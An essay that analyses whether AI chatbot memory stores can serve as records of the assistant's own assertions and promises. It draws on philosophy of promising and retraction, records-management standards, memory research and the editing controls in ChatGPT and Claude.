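A record might create a commitment, so that nobody would owe anything without the entry. It might prove a commitment that would exist anyway. Or the speaker might check it to find out what to do.

Some commitments exist only because they are recorded. In Hamblin's games, a player is committed to exactly what the rules put on the list, and an online auction house may count a bid only once its system has registered it. If conversation worked like this, deleting the record of an answer the assistant gave on Monday would end its commitment to that answer.

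Promises between people don't seem to work like this. Forgetting a promise doesn't cancel it, just as forgetting an assertion doesn't cancel the assertion. A human adviser who promises the student a reference, writes nothing down and forgets still owes it to her. He also couldn't free himself by writing the promise in his diary and then tearing out the page.

The adviser is an easy case, though, because a reminder can bring the promise back to him. *Memory and Commitment to Do*, a post on a philosophy blog, imagines an agent that lacks long-term memory for commitments and can hold one in working memory only while the project occupies its attention. The post argues that remembering a commitment differs from remembering a fact, because the standing commitment becomes active again and the agent doesn't look up a description of what it agreed to do. On that view, an agent without this kind of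 memory lacks more than information about its commitments.

Once a session ends, a chatbot with no memory store is in much the same position as an adviser who has forgotten his promise. One could reply that only someone like the adviser remains bound, because he might still remember the promise and the chatbot never could. Telling the chatbot to keep its word would achieve nothing, because no trace of the promise remains in it.

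This reply has some force, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a speaker must have some way of recovering its promises before anyone can rely on any of them. It doesn't show that each entry in the record creates the promise it records. A man with severe amnesia might write his promises in a notebook and read it every morning, which makes it reasonable for others to accept his word. But if he promises to meet a friend and neglects to write it down, he still breaks a promise when he fails to appear, and neglecting to record it is part of what he did wrong.

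The reply is less of a problem for assertions, because the student can quote Monday's claim back to the assistant, provided it has reason to believe her. This doesn't work for the promised reminder, because if she has to remember the deadline to remind the assistant, she no longer needs its reminder.

Whether a chatbot can be bound at all remains open, but a record can be useful without creating the chatbot's commitments. It can prove them or guide the assistant, and a document may be good for one purpose and bad for the other. Suppose the adviser has "Scholarship closes 15 March" in his calendar and then learns that the date is 1 March. He should overwrite the entry so that he gives the next student the right date, but doing so destroys the evidence of what he told the first one.

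### What records managers ask for

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, defines a record partly by its purpose, which is to provide evidence as well as to be useful to the person or organisation that keeps it. A memory aid only has to help its user. A sticky note that says "15/3" may do that even though a stranger couldn't tell who wrote it, when, or what the date refers to.

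The 2016 edition of the standard lists four marks of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as, and if the stated author created it at the stated time. An entry attributed to Monday's session would not be authentic if the student had written it on Thursday. A record is reliable if people can trust it as a full and accurate account of what happened. The standard therefore calls for someone with direct knowledge, or a system routinely used for that business, to create the record at the time or soon afterwards.

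A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. Authorised people may still annotate it or add to it, but they must mark their changes so that others can trace them. A record is usable if people can find, retrieve, present and interpret it within a reasonable time. If the student had to write to the company and wait a month to see Monday's answer, she would get it too late to apply.

An accurate record of what the assistant said must preserve its wrong answers. This is an awkward requirement for a memory feature, which is most useful to its user when it replaces old information with new.

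### Six requirements

The standard was written with organisations in mind, and it doesn't separate assertions from concessions or say who may release whom from a promise. Hamblin, Walton and Krabbe deal with the arguing but have much less reason to worry about forged or missing documents. Together they suggest a test for a commitment record, meaning a lasting representation of who committed to what, and when, that people can consult to hold the speaker to it:

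1. The entry names the speaker. "The assistant said 15 March" passes, but "deadline 15 March" does not.
2. It keeps the content, the force and any hedges. A reader can tell whether the speaker asserted, guessed, conceded or promised.
3. It has a date, precise enough to put a claim and its retraction in order.
4. The record covers the claims in dispute. If it contains only a selection, a missing entry doesn't show that the speaker never made the claim.
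5. An entry changes only visibly, and only through someone entitled to change it. The speaker may retract an assertion, but only the person who received a promise may release the speaker from it.
6. Both parties can consult it. Each can then check the other's account before the argument goes any further.

An entry that met the first three requirements might read, "On Monday at 10.14 the assistant told the user, without qualification, that applications close on 15 March." If the assistant withdrew the date on Friday, a second entry would record this and leave the first in place. Hamblin's store would delete the first entry, so it does not meet the fifth requirement, even though both players can see the deletion happen.

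The sixth requirement also affects when silence can count as agreement. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) keeps a group of experts' observations, verdicts, advice and concerns in public commitment stores. The dialogue ends only when everyone consents, and the system then treats all unchallenged statements as agreed. This is reasonable when participants can see every store and refuse to end the dialogue, but it would be unfair to treat the student as having accepted an entry she had never been able to read.

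A record needs all six to prove what the assistant said. Without the speaker's name or the hedges, the student might hold the assistant to something it never claimed. If changes weren't marked, either side could rewrite Monday's answer, and if only one side could read the record, the other would have to trust that side's account of it.

A record that only has to guide the assistant needs to meet fewer requirements. The assistant has to find the promise in the store, recognise it as its own, and see exactly what it promised. This calls for the first two requirements, and the fourth for outstanding promises. The record needs a date when the wording depends on it, as in "I'll check again tomorrow". Changes don't have to be traceable as long as the current text is right. The other party doesn't need access either, just as a person can keep promises using a private diary.

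If entries created commitments, the record would automatically meet the fourth requirement, because no commitments would exist outside it. The record would still have to identify the speaker and the content, and the parties would still need to be able to see their commitments. Control over changes would matter even more than when the record only serves as proof, since anyone who could edit the record could impose or cancel a promise.

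Good evidence can also be useless as guidance if it is stored in the wrong place. If the student saved an exact copy of "I'll remind you a week before" on her own computer, she could use it to show what the assistant had promised, but it wouldn't make the reminder arrive.

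## What selection and summary do to the assistant's own claims

The student can find Monday's answer in a memory store on Friday only if the software selected what the assistant said and kept its wording. The companies designed their stores for personalization, which doesn't require either step.

### What the stores select

OpenAI says memory helps ChatGPT learn a user's "preferences, projects, and constraints". It judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries forward useful context, follows the user's preferences, and stays current as time passes. An assistant could meet all three standards without keeping any of its own statements. The examples Anthropic gives for Claude are also about the user.

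Neither company rules out storing the assistant's statements, but a deadline is still unlikely to be stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, under which ChatGPT should not save short-lived or trivial facts unless the user explicitly asks. A deadline a few weeks away is short-lived by most standards, although a dispute over who named the date may begin only after it has passed.

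Some developers exclude the assistant's half of the conversation. Mem0, an open-source memory system, uses a language model to extract short facts from conversations. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reprints custom instructions that another research project wrote for this step when testing Mem0. They cover names, specific details and the dates of events, and include the rule "Extract memories only from user messages, not incorporating assistant responses." Under that rule, Mem0 would keep nothing the assistant told the student on Monday. If she had replied, "Good, so I have until the fifteenth", Mem0 could have stored the date, but as something she had said.

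This is a sensible way to save space. Much of what an assistant writes is general information that it could produce again, whereas only the user can tell it about her allergies. Leaving out the assistant's replies also keeps some of its mistakes from returning as stored facts. But under the same rule, the assistant's assertions remain only in the transcripts unless they are stored as facts about the user.

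### One answer before and after compression

Suppose the assistant had been more careful on Monday and told the student, "The deadline is probably 15 March, but check the site." The memory software then reduces the conversation to one line: "User is applying for a scholarship due 15 March."

| | Monday's answer | Stored entry |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The assistant | Missing; the entry mentions only the user |
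| Hedge | "Probably" | Missing |
| Date of the statement | Monday, as the transcript shows | Missing; the only date is the deadline |
| Source | The scholarship's site, which the student should check | Missing |

The entry is a good note for personalization because it is short and describes the student's plans correctly. If the deadline is 15 March, it is also entirely accurate. But it presents the assistant's claim about the deadline as a fact about the user, like the subject she studies.

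If the hedge were dropped, nothing in the store would show that the assistant had told the student to check. If the date of the statement were missing, nobody could tell from the entry whether it came before or after a correction. The assistant would also have no pointer to the page that could settle the matter if the reference to the site were left out.

On Friday, the model would receive this line with no sign that the assistant had guessed the date in another session. If the student asked when applications close, it might well reply, "15 March, as you mentioned." If she objected that the assistant had told her, the only evidence in the model's input would suggest that the date came from her. In this respect the entry is worse than an empty store, which would give the model no evidence about who supplied the date. If the software then summarized Friday's session too, the date would appear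 in the summaries of two conversations, and the second could look like confirmation of the first.

Experiments have found related losses, though mostly in what users say. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined how language models write notes about a passing remark. In each trial, a model wrote memory notes after a chat about something ordinary, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. In some chats, the user made a remark that touched on anxiety, numbers or forms. After such a remark, four of the five models mentioned one of those subjects in 99% or 100% of cases, and the fifth, Claude Haiku, did so in 78%. Without the remark, the rates were between 0% and 5%. The paper concludes that all the models turned a passing remark into a stored trait. A note that changed "probably 15 March" to "due 15 March" would likewise be more definite than what the speaker said.

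The experiment also measured how often later answers omitted important information. The notes raised this rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model, compared with the same chat without the remark. According to the paper, this was the only model with a clear effect. So a stored trait can sometimes affect what the assistant later tells the user.

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) measured how much of the wording of correct answers remained in the stored text, and found that extracted facts lost 14.5% more information than the original dialogue. This measure can miss the loss of a qualifier. If the expected answer is "15 March", the compressed entry contains all of it, and the missing "probably" does not lower the score.

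In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures. They recorded every step in four memory systems, and annotators traced each of 160 wrong answers to the earliest operation that had decisively gone wrong. They then used a language model to trace failures automatically and write reports on two of the systems. According to the report on Mem0, that system's extraction step tended to keep high-level information about the user and drop fine detail.

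Developers can make a chatbot's memory search short entries while still keeping the original conversation. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnSIMem* that a summary may omit "the qualifier, timestamp, or wording that makes an answer correct". Their system therefore uses short entries only to locate the original text. An entry might contain "scholarship" and "deadline: 15 March", along with a link to the relevant part of Monday's conversation. When a question matches the entry, the software follows the link and gives the model the original turns, with their speakers and times. The model would then see that the assistant had supplied the date and had added "probably".

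### What real memory entries contain

Few outsiders can examine the memory stores of ordinary users. Dash and colleagues got access by recruiting 80 ChatGPT users who requested their own data under European data protection law and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The researchers searched the files for messages to the "bio" tool, which writes saved memories, and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the users.

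ChatGPT had created nearly all of these entries without being asked. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases (4%). Of all the entries, 52% contained psychological information, most often about what the user wanted, and 28% contained personal data as the law defines it.

Three of the published entries help show what happens to ChatGPT's own contributions. One describes a user who had been unfamiliar with Gantt charts and now knew that people use them to manage projects. The explanation very likely came from ChatGPT, but the entry records only that the user learned it. If the explanation had been wrong, the store would have contained the user's false belief without its source.

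Another entry followed a request to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer. It reads, in part, that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". That job isn't in the request, so ChatGPT probably chose it, but the entry doesn't include who made the choice.

The third does mention ChatGPT, noting that the user relies heavily on its advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. This is useful background for later conversations, but it includes none of the advice. A user who became ill after following a recommendation couldn't learn from this entry what ChatGPT had told her.

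Dash and colleagues also examined how faithfully the entries represented the conversations. Entries' direct word overlap averaged 84% with the user's whole history and 47% with only the message that triggered the entry. They also had GPT-4o rate how well the user's messages supported each entry. Given the whole history, it judged 77% to be directly stated or paraphrased, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to have weak support or none. One of the weaker cases was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after the user asked for bands like Nirvana.

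The researchers conclude that most entries are faithful, but they compared the entries with users' messages and earlier memories, not with ChatGPT's replies. An accurate entry about something ChatGPT had said could therefore score low for lack of support. But "User is applying for a scholarship due 15 March" would score well if the student had repeated the date or an earlier memory already contained it. The results are good evidence that the entries mostly match what users said, but they don't show how often ChatGPT's own claims enter the store or what happens to them there.

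The sample was also small, nearly three-quarters male, and mainly from the United States and Europe. The entries came from the older list of saved memories, before OpenAI rebuilt the system in June 2026. No comparable collection exists for the new version, which keeps revising what it has stored.

### When the software updates an old entry

OpenAI illustrates automatic revision with a trip. When a user mentions plans to visit Singapore, ChatGPT stores "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, it changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so that when the user is back in California and asks for late-night take-out, it recommends restaurants near the user's home instead of places in Singapore.

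Replacing outdated text helps this user, and systems that do it well score better on benchmarks. In one example from *Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025), a user mentions a client meeting on Tuesday at 2 p.m. and later moves it to Friday at 3 p.m. The correct answer to "When is the client meeting?" is Friday at 3 p.m. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a benchmark called Memora, in which a correct response must not use memories that later information has invalidated. Both benchmarks measure something people want from an assistant.

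A record would instead keep the dated statement about Tuesday and add a dated statement about Friday. If a colleague complained that nobody had told her about the change, the two entries would show who had announced it and when. The sentence "The client meeting is on Friday" would not show this, although it is better input for the assistant.

OpenAI's example also shows that a revision can add a claim nobody made. The user said she was going to Singapore, but the revised entry records that she went. This is a reasonable inference once enough time has passed, since most planned trips take place, but the entry is false if her employer cancelled the trip and she didn't mention it.

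The same kind of revision could do more harm to a promise. Suppose the store did contain "The assistant will remind the user a week before the deadline". OpenAI gives no example of an entry like this, and its software might handle one correctly. But if the software treated the promise as it treats the trip, the entry would become "The assistant reminded the user a week before the deadline" once the date had passed, even if the assistant had never sent the reminder.

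Updates can also change the date attached to a statement. The report that Deng and colleagues generated on Mem0 identifies cases in which an update changed a memory's time but not its content. This may not matter much for a food preference, but if a claim the assistant made on Monday were dated Friday, it might seem to come after the assistant's correction, and the student could no longer show that the assistant had changed its answer.

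*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT could also lose information from users when it revised its memory. In August 2024, the researchers had people enter short conversation histories into ChatGPT and then ask questions in a new session. ChatGPT usually recorded the relevant fact soon after the user mentioned it, but often altered it later when compressing the history. OpenAI has changed the method twice since this first version of ChatGPT's memory.

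An assistant can keep old statements and still use the new ones. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a timeline that records when each fact was asserted and when another superseded it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) applies a database technique that stores both when each fact was true in the world and when the system recorded it, so the software can look up either the current state or an earlier one. On ten questions about facts that had changed, both kinds of lookup found the relevant material in eight cases. The sample is too small to establish much, but the results give no sign that the older entries interfered.

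### What the recall scores measure

OpenAI compared the versions of ChatGPT's memory that Plus and Pro users had in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and reports that it has improved greatly. Press reports give the scores for factual recall as 41.5%, 67.9% and 82.8%. If these figures are right, the score roughly doubled in two years.

According to OpenAI, the test measured whether ChatGPT could recall facts about the user, such as which camera she owns, and use them correctly. OpenAI's other two evaluations cover preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and changes over time, as in the Singapore example. As OpenAI describes them, none of the three evaluations checks whether ChatGPT can recall what it told the user in an earlier session. A system could score 100% on factual recall without retaining any of Monday's answer, so the rise to 82.8% is little evidence that users can more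 easily hold ChatGPT to what it said.

Independent researchers have also paid much more attention to what users say than to what assistants say. Pakhomov and colleagues compared nine earlier benchmarks and found that seven had no questions about the assistant's own statements. Of the other two, one covered them partially and LongMemEval covered them in limited scenarios. The benchmark Pakhomov and colleagues built has a separate category for these statements, which contains 12,745 of its 75,336 questions. In their example, the assistant recommends Linear, a program for tracking a team's work, and the user later asks, "What project management tool did you recommend for my team?"

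LongMemEval was an early attempt to fill this gap. Some of its 500 questions ask about a fact that the assistant stated in one past session. Wu and colleagues left these questions out when they tested ChatGPT and Coze, another commercial chatbot, because "the systems do not remember any information given by the assistant". On 97 questions of other types, ChatGPT scored 58% with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, compared with 92% when GPT-4o could read the complete history. Both ChatGPT scores overstate its memory for conversations, because the test skipped a kind of question that the researchers expected it to fail.

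Later results on LongMemEval indicate that performance on these questions depends heavily on what a system stores. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* describes a store built only from the user's words. Searches of that store returned the right material in the top ten results for nine out of ten questions about the user's statements, but for only two out of ten about the assistant's. The samples are tiny, but the gap is large, and the obvious explanation is that the store did not contain the assistant's words.

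The assistant's statements are not especially hard to recall when a system has access to them. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) compares four methods on LongMemEval. With GPT-4o mini, the methods correctly answered 82% to 89% of questions about the assistant's statements and 79% to 89% of questions about the user's. With GPT-4.1 mini, they correctly answered 82% to 98% and 86% to 95%, respectively. Meng and colleagues, whose system preserves the original turns from both sides, report 92.8% across all question types. So ChatGPT kept nothing from its own side in 2024 because of its design, not because of a general limit on what language models can recall.

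Even a perfect score on such questions would not show that a system had a record of its claims. The user's question about the recommended tool already assumes that the assistant recommended one, and the expected answer is a single word, "Linear". A system might produce that answer from a store that contained only "The user's team tracks issues in Linear". The question doesn't test whether the system recorded how firmly the assistant recommended Linear, or on what day. In the student's case, a test of such a record would ask who first mentioned 15 March, how certain they were, and when they said it.

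A good test would also include things the assistant never said. LongMemEval does something similar with 30 questions that rest on false premises, which the assistant should decline to answer. A user may be mistaken or dishonest when she says, "You promised me a reminder," and an assistant that always agrees is no more useful for settling the dispute than one that has forgotten everything.

### Human memory is selective too

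A defender of these features could reply that people also remember selectively. By Friday, a human adviser would probably remember the gist of Monday's conversation, but not his exact words. He might forget that he had said "probably", or come to believe that the student had mentioned the date first. We don't usually think this makes him unfit to give advice, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a chatbot.

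This is a reasonable defence of selective memory as an aid to conversation. But we don't treat the adviser's memory as a record either. An office that may have to prove what its advisers told people asks them to keep notes or copies of letters, because it expects them to forget. If a chatbot's memory resembles the adviser's, the chatbot also needs a separate record.

The comparison also leaves out how one-sided the selection is. The adviser may forget parts of what both he and the student said, but a store designed around the user keeps more of her half of the conversation than of the assistant's. An assistant with such a store could remind her that she had promised to finish her essay by Friday but have no record of its own promise to check the draft.

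Chat search can still recover the original wording, including "probably" and "check the site", even if the memory software has changed or dropped it. Searching the original text can also work better than searching a compressed version. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) examines MemPalace, a memory system whose developers tested both on the LongMemEval benchmark. A session containing the answer appeared in the first five results for 96.6% of questions when the search used verbatim text, and for 84.2% when it used a compressed version.

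The paper notes that this is the most generous way to measure recall, because one correct session among the five is enough. It also measures only the search, and the model still has to find the right sentence and use it. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when Wu and colleagues gave it only the relevant sessions, but 61% when they gave it a history of about 115,000 tokens that included them. Newer models may do better, and a search that returns a few passages leaves the model much less to read. Still, finding the right conversation doesn't guarantee a correct account of what the assistant said in it.

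Users who have chat search and still have the transcript can therefore recover the assistant's words that were lost in compression. But the record is then the transcript, not the memory store, and the store may even make a search less likely. If Friday's input already includes "User is applying for a scholarship due 15 March", the model can answer "When do applications close?" without searching. The student can still ask it to find Monday's conversation, but she first has to suspect that the short answer left something out.

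## Editing and erasure: who may change the record

Suppose a memory store did keep the line "On Monday the assistant told the user that the deadline is probably 15 March." On Wednesday, either the student or the software could rewrite or delete it. OpenAI tells people that they are in control of ChatGPT's memory, and Anthropic announced Claude's topic files with the words "you decide what's in it". People reasonably want this control over notes about themselves, but this line also records what the assistant said, so deleting it could mean anything from releasing the assistant from a promise to destroying evidence.

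### What users can change

The controls differ between plans and devices, but most users of the current versions have something like these:

| Action | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Enter a correction on the summary page, or edit a saved memory | Edit a topic, or tell Claude in a chat what to change |
| Delete | Delete a saved memory or an item in the summary | Delete a topic |
| Suppress | Select "Don't mention this again" | Turn memory off for a single chat |
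| Pause | Turn Memory off | Select "Pause memory" |
| Reset | Select "Delete and turn off memory" | Select "Reset memory" |

A correction may not end up in the user's own words. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, users edit a topic by describing in a prompt bar what Claude should change. If the student typed "It was Claude who gave me the date", she would need to read the new entry to see whether it made that clear.

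"Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often, but OpenAI says it doesn't delete the source. If the student used it on the scholarship answer, Monday's chat would still contain that answer.

Pausing also works differently in the two products. Claude never adds conversations held during a pause to its memory, even after the user switches memory back on. ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats that remain in the user's history. So if the student had turned memory off on Monday and on again on Thursday, ChatGPT might have created memories from Monday's conversation by Friday. Resetting with "Delete and turn off memory" also leaves past chats in place, so if she later turns memory on, ChatGPT may derive the deleted information from them again.

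Other people can also affect the record. A parent can manage some memory controls on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account, and the owner of a company's Claude account can turn memory off for everyone in it. In August 2026 Anthropic warned that turning it off would permanently delete every member's entries. Anthropic has since changed the rule and now keeps the entries, but says members can't view or delete them while memory is off. Claude can't access them during that time either.

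Some organizations also limit how long Claude keeps chats. Where this limit covers memory, Claude's software deletes entries that have not been updated within that time. It can also remove part of an entry, so a surviving entry may be incomplete.

### When one copy outlives another

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a saved memory such as "Scholarship due 15 March" may remain after the student deletes Monday's chat, and the chat remains if she deletes only the memory. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, and then to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The changes can still take time to spread through the system.

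Claude's topic files also remain when a user deletes the conversation they came from, whereas Anthropic removed deleted conversations from the older daily summary.

A chat without a memory entry is still good evidence in a dispute, although the assistant may not look at it unless the student asks. A memory entry is much weaker evidence once its chat is gone, because the assistant can repeat the date but nobody can check where it came from or whether the assistant had said "probably". A user who deletes old chats but never opens her memory settings will be left with entries she can't check.

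### What trace a change leaves

ChatGPT comes closest to offering tracked changes. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro users on the web view and restore earlier versions of their saved memories. If an entry had changed from "probably 15 March" to "1 March", the student could look up the older wording. But OpenAI lists this feature as a control for saved memories, not for the summary that the system keeps rewriting. Comparing versions also shows what changed, but not necessarily whether the user or the software changed it.

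In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user asks for version history and a way to pin exact memories so that the system can't rewrite or merge them. The user was worried about losing preferences and instructions, but anyone who wanted to preserve a promise would need the same features.

OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. These logs would be little help to the student because OpenAI doesn't offer them to users to settle disputes, and if she deleted an entry in January, the log could be gone before the March deadline.

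Claude's organization accounts leave even less of a record of memory edits. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organization, but it says that "individual member memory edits aren't logged". Data exports include memory entries, so someone who exported her data on Monday and again on Friday could show that an entry had changed, but not who changed it.

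### Memories from another assistant

Users can also add text from elsewhere to a memory store. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can paste into their old assistant to make it list every stored memory, with the date saved if available. Users can edit the reply before pasting it into a text box. Claude then extracts what it considers the key information and rewrites it as separate entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate the imported memories.

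The prompt instructs the old assistant to preserve "my words verbatim where possible", meaning the user's words. It covers her instructions, personal details, projects, tools and preferences, but not what the assistant told her. When the blogger DeepakNess (2026) tried the prompt in Gemini, one entry, dated 15 February 2026, recorded that he used n8n, an automation program, and had "asked for help with expressions", but didn't include the help Gemini gave him.

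Google's Gemini also accepts whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload their chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue the old chats in Gemini. Uploading a newer export overwrites the chats they imported before. Google doesn't offer any of this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Suppose the student got her answer from ChatGPT and then moved the chat to Gemini. Gemini is now like an adviser who has taken over a colleague's files. She can ask Gemini to check the date, but she can't fairly say "You told me". If Gemini reads the chat and tells her that the deadline is 15 March, it makes its own assertion and has to answer for it. Google marks imported chats with an icon, which helps the student keep the two assistants apart. A pasted memory entry has to name the original assistant in its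 text, or nobody will be able to tell where it came from.

### Why a listener can release but not retract

The delete button removes a promise from the chatbot's memory in the same way as an assertion. But the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it, whereas a listener can't retract an assertion on the speaker's behalf.

Someone who makes a promise owes the promised act to the person who received the promise, and people can normally give up their claim to something they are owed. The student can therefore release the assistant from its promise to remind her.

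In *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, Ronquist sets out the ordinary view in the first premise and then questions it. Conventionalists hold that breaking a promise is wrong because it undermines or exploits the useful social practice of promising. If that is the full explanation, the promise-breaker seems to wrong everyone who relies on the practice, and it is unclear why one recipient could release him from the promise. A conventionalist can answer that the practice includes a rule about release, just as a library's rules might allow a reader to give up her place in the queue for a book even though the rules exist for everyone's benefit.

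Other theories can more easily explain how the student could end the assistant's duty to remind her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative power views, which hold that promisers bind themselves directly by what they say, and expectation views, which hold that the obligation comes from the expectations promisers create. If the assistant's duty depends on the student wanting to be able to count on a reminder, she can end it by no longer wanting one.

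*Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* (Molina 2023) argues that a person can owe someone an obligation and still have the power to release herself from it, contrary to the common view that only the recipient can release her. This doesn't affect the argument here, which assumes only that the recipient can grant release. But it leaves open whether "I'll remind you" was a full promise or something the assistant was free to call off.

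A speaker who asserts something vouches for it, and a retraction withdraws that support. Nobody else can withdraw it for her unless she has authorised them, as a company might authorise a press officer. The student has no authority to speak for the assistant, so she can't retract Monday's answer.

Philosophers who study retraction mostly describe it as something speakers do to their own earlier acts. John MacFarlane wrote in 2011 that to retract an assertion is to "take it back", which makes it "null and void". Caponetto (2018), in *Undoing things with words*, calls retraction a second-order speech act, meaning one that operates on another speech act. It cancels the commitments that the first act created but not the effects it has already caused. If the student has already planned her month around 15 March, the assistant can withdraw the date, but she has still spent that time. Caponetto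 also distinguishes retraction from amendment, which changes the strength of an earlier act, as when a speaker changes "It's the fifteenth" to "It's probably the fifteenth".

*Nevermind*, a chapter on retraction as a speech act, gives listeners a larger role. It follows MacFarlane in holding that a cooperative speaker retracts when she discovers that a claim was false or that she can't keep a promise. But it treats a retraction as a proposal to change what the people in the conversation jointly accept, which takes effect only if they agree. This seems right for promises, since "I can't remind you after all" is partly a request for release, which the student may refuse. She has less power over an assertion. If the assistant withdraws 15 March, she can still believe the date and complain about the trouble it caused, but she can't make the assistant keep vouching for it. Even if she could reject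 a retraction, she couldn't make one on the assistant's behalf.

Löhr's point that speakers owe assertions, as well as promises, to somebody in particular raises a harder objection. If the assistant owes the student good grounds for the date, she should be able to waive them, just as she can waive the reminder. If she says, "Don't worry about it, I've found the notice," the assistant no longer has to justify the date to her. But it has still told her 15 March, and if she had passed the date on to a classmate, the classmate could still ask for the grounds. When she waives a promised reminder, by contrast, the assistant has nothing left to do. So a listener can excuse the speaker from justifying an assertion to her, but the assertion stands until the speaker withdraws it.

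### Four changes to the student's record

Each change in the table is technically simple. What it amounts to depends on who made it and, in some cases, on why.

| Change to the store | What it amounts to | Does it end a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes the assistant's promise | Release, if she means to give up the promised act | Yes, if it is a release |
| The user deletes the assistant's assertion | Loss of evidence, and tampering if she does it to mislead | No |
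| The user inserts a claim that the assistant never made | Forgery if she knows it is false, otherwise a mistake | No, and it doesn't create one |
| The system overwrites the assistant's own claim | Silent alteration | No, unless the assistant also tells the user |

The student deletes the stored promise "The assistant will remind the user a week before the deadline" because she has already applied. By deleting it, she releases the assistant from the promise without having to say so. Similarly, under American commercial law, a lender can cancel a debt by deliberately destroying the promissory note.

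But she might delete the entry for other reasons. Perhaps she shares a laptop with another applicant, or she resets the whole memory to remove an old question about her health. Then she hasn't released the assistant from its promise to remind her, but she has made it less likely to keep that promise. If no reminder comes, she can hardly blame the assistant, just as a hotel guest who asked for a wake-up call and then unplugged the phone can hardly blame the hotel.

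The deletion alone doesn't show which of these happened. She could make it clear by writing "I don't need the reminder any more" in the chat. She would also have to cancel any scheduled task that ChatGPT had created for the reminder.

If a student deletes a memory entry recording a date the assistant gave her, she changes the evidence but doesn't retract the assistant's statement. The deletion may hurt either side. If the entry was "The assistant told the user 15 March", she has weakened her own case. If it was "The assistant told the user probably 15 March and advised her to check the site", she has removed the caveat and advice that help the assistant. Deleting that second entry would be tampering if she did it just before complaining that nobody had warned her, but not if she did it months earlier to keep her plans private, though the store would look the same afterwards.

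In the third case, the student adds "The assistant promised to review the user's essay by Friday", knowing that it made no such promise. On Friday the model receives this line in its input and may have nothing to check it against. The entry is a forgery because it attributes to the assistant words it never said, and the student means to pass it off as genuine. It creates no promise, since only the assistant could have made one. If the assistant accepts the entry and replies that it will review the essay tonight, it makes a new promise on Friday.

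Honest users can create false entries too. The student might confuse the date the assistant gave with the one her friend gave, or import a memory in which "the assistant" meant ChatGPT but now seems to mean Claude. Security researchers have also shown that content from outside a conversation can add false memories to an assistant's store. So an entry that doesn't match what the assistant said isn't enough to accuse the user of forging it.

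In the last case, the software replaces "The assistant told the user 15 March" with "The deadline is 1 March". The change comes from the speaker's side, and the speaker is entitled to withdraw its claims. But on Caponetto's account a retraction is itself a speech act, and the student has heard nothing, so Monday's claim stands. If an adviser crosses out a date in his own file and tells nobody, the student will still turn up on the fifteenth. The edit also removes the best evidence of the original claim.

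This is silent alteration even if no one meant to deceive her. The system may just be keeping its notes current, as it does when a planned trip is over. The assistant would only have to tell her, "On Monday I said 15 March, and that was wrong", before or after the software updates the entry, to make the change a retraction.

If the software instead overwrites a promise, the problem is worse, because on the ordinary view the promiser can't release itself. On Molina's view it could, if the original undertaking was of the weaker kind. Even then, a student counting on a reminder would have good reason to expect a warning that it wasn't coming.

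### The case for leaving users in control

There are strong reasons to let users keep the power to edit, and privacy is the most obvious. Dash and colleagues examined real memory entries and found that about half contained psychological information about the user. Someone who asked a chatbot about a miscarriage or a debt shouldn't have to leave that information on a company's servers so that she can quote the chatbot's advice later. She is also the one who gets hurt if the entry leaks or appears on a shared screen, so it makes sense to let her decide whether the record is worth that risk.

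Users also need to be able to correct errors. A wrong entry can affect every later session, and usually only the user can notice it. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects a company's old name once in a topic file so that all later conversations get it right. If the memory were frozen to preserve evidence, Claude would keep using the old name, and someone whose assistant had wrongly recorded an illness would keep getting advice for it.

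The company also has power over the record because it designs the store, decides what goes into it and can change the rules, as Anthropic did for organization accounts. Without her own controls, the user would depend on the company's version of what she had said. An adviser who took notes on a client would not seem more accountable for refusing to let her correct them.

European law supports much of this. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to rectification, which lets them require a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, for instance when the company no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal basis.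 A memory entry recording what an assistant told an identifiable student about her application is very probably personal data.

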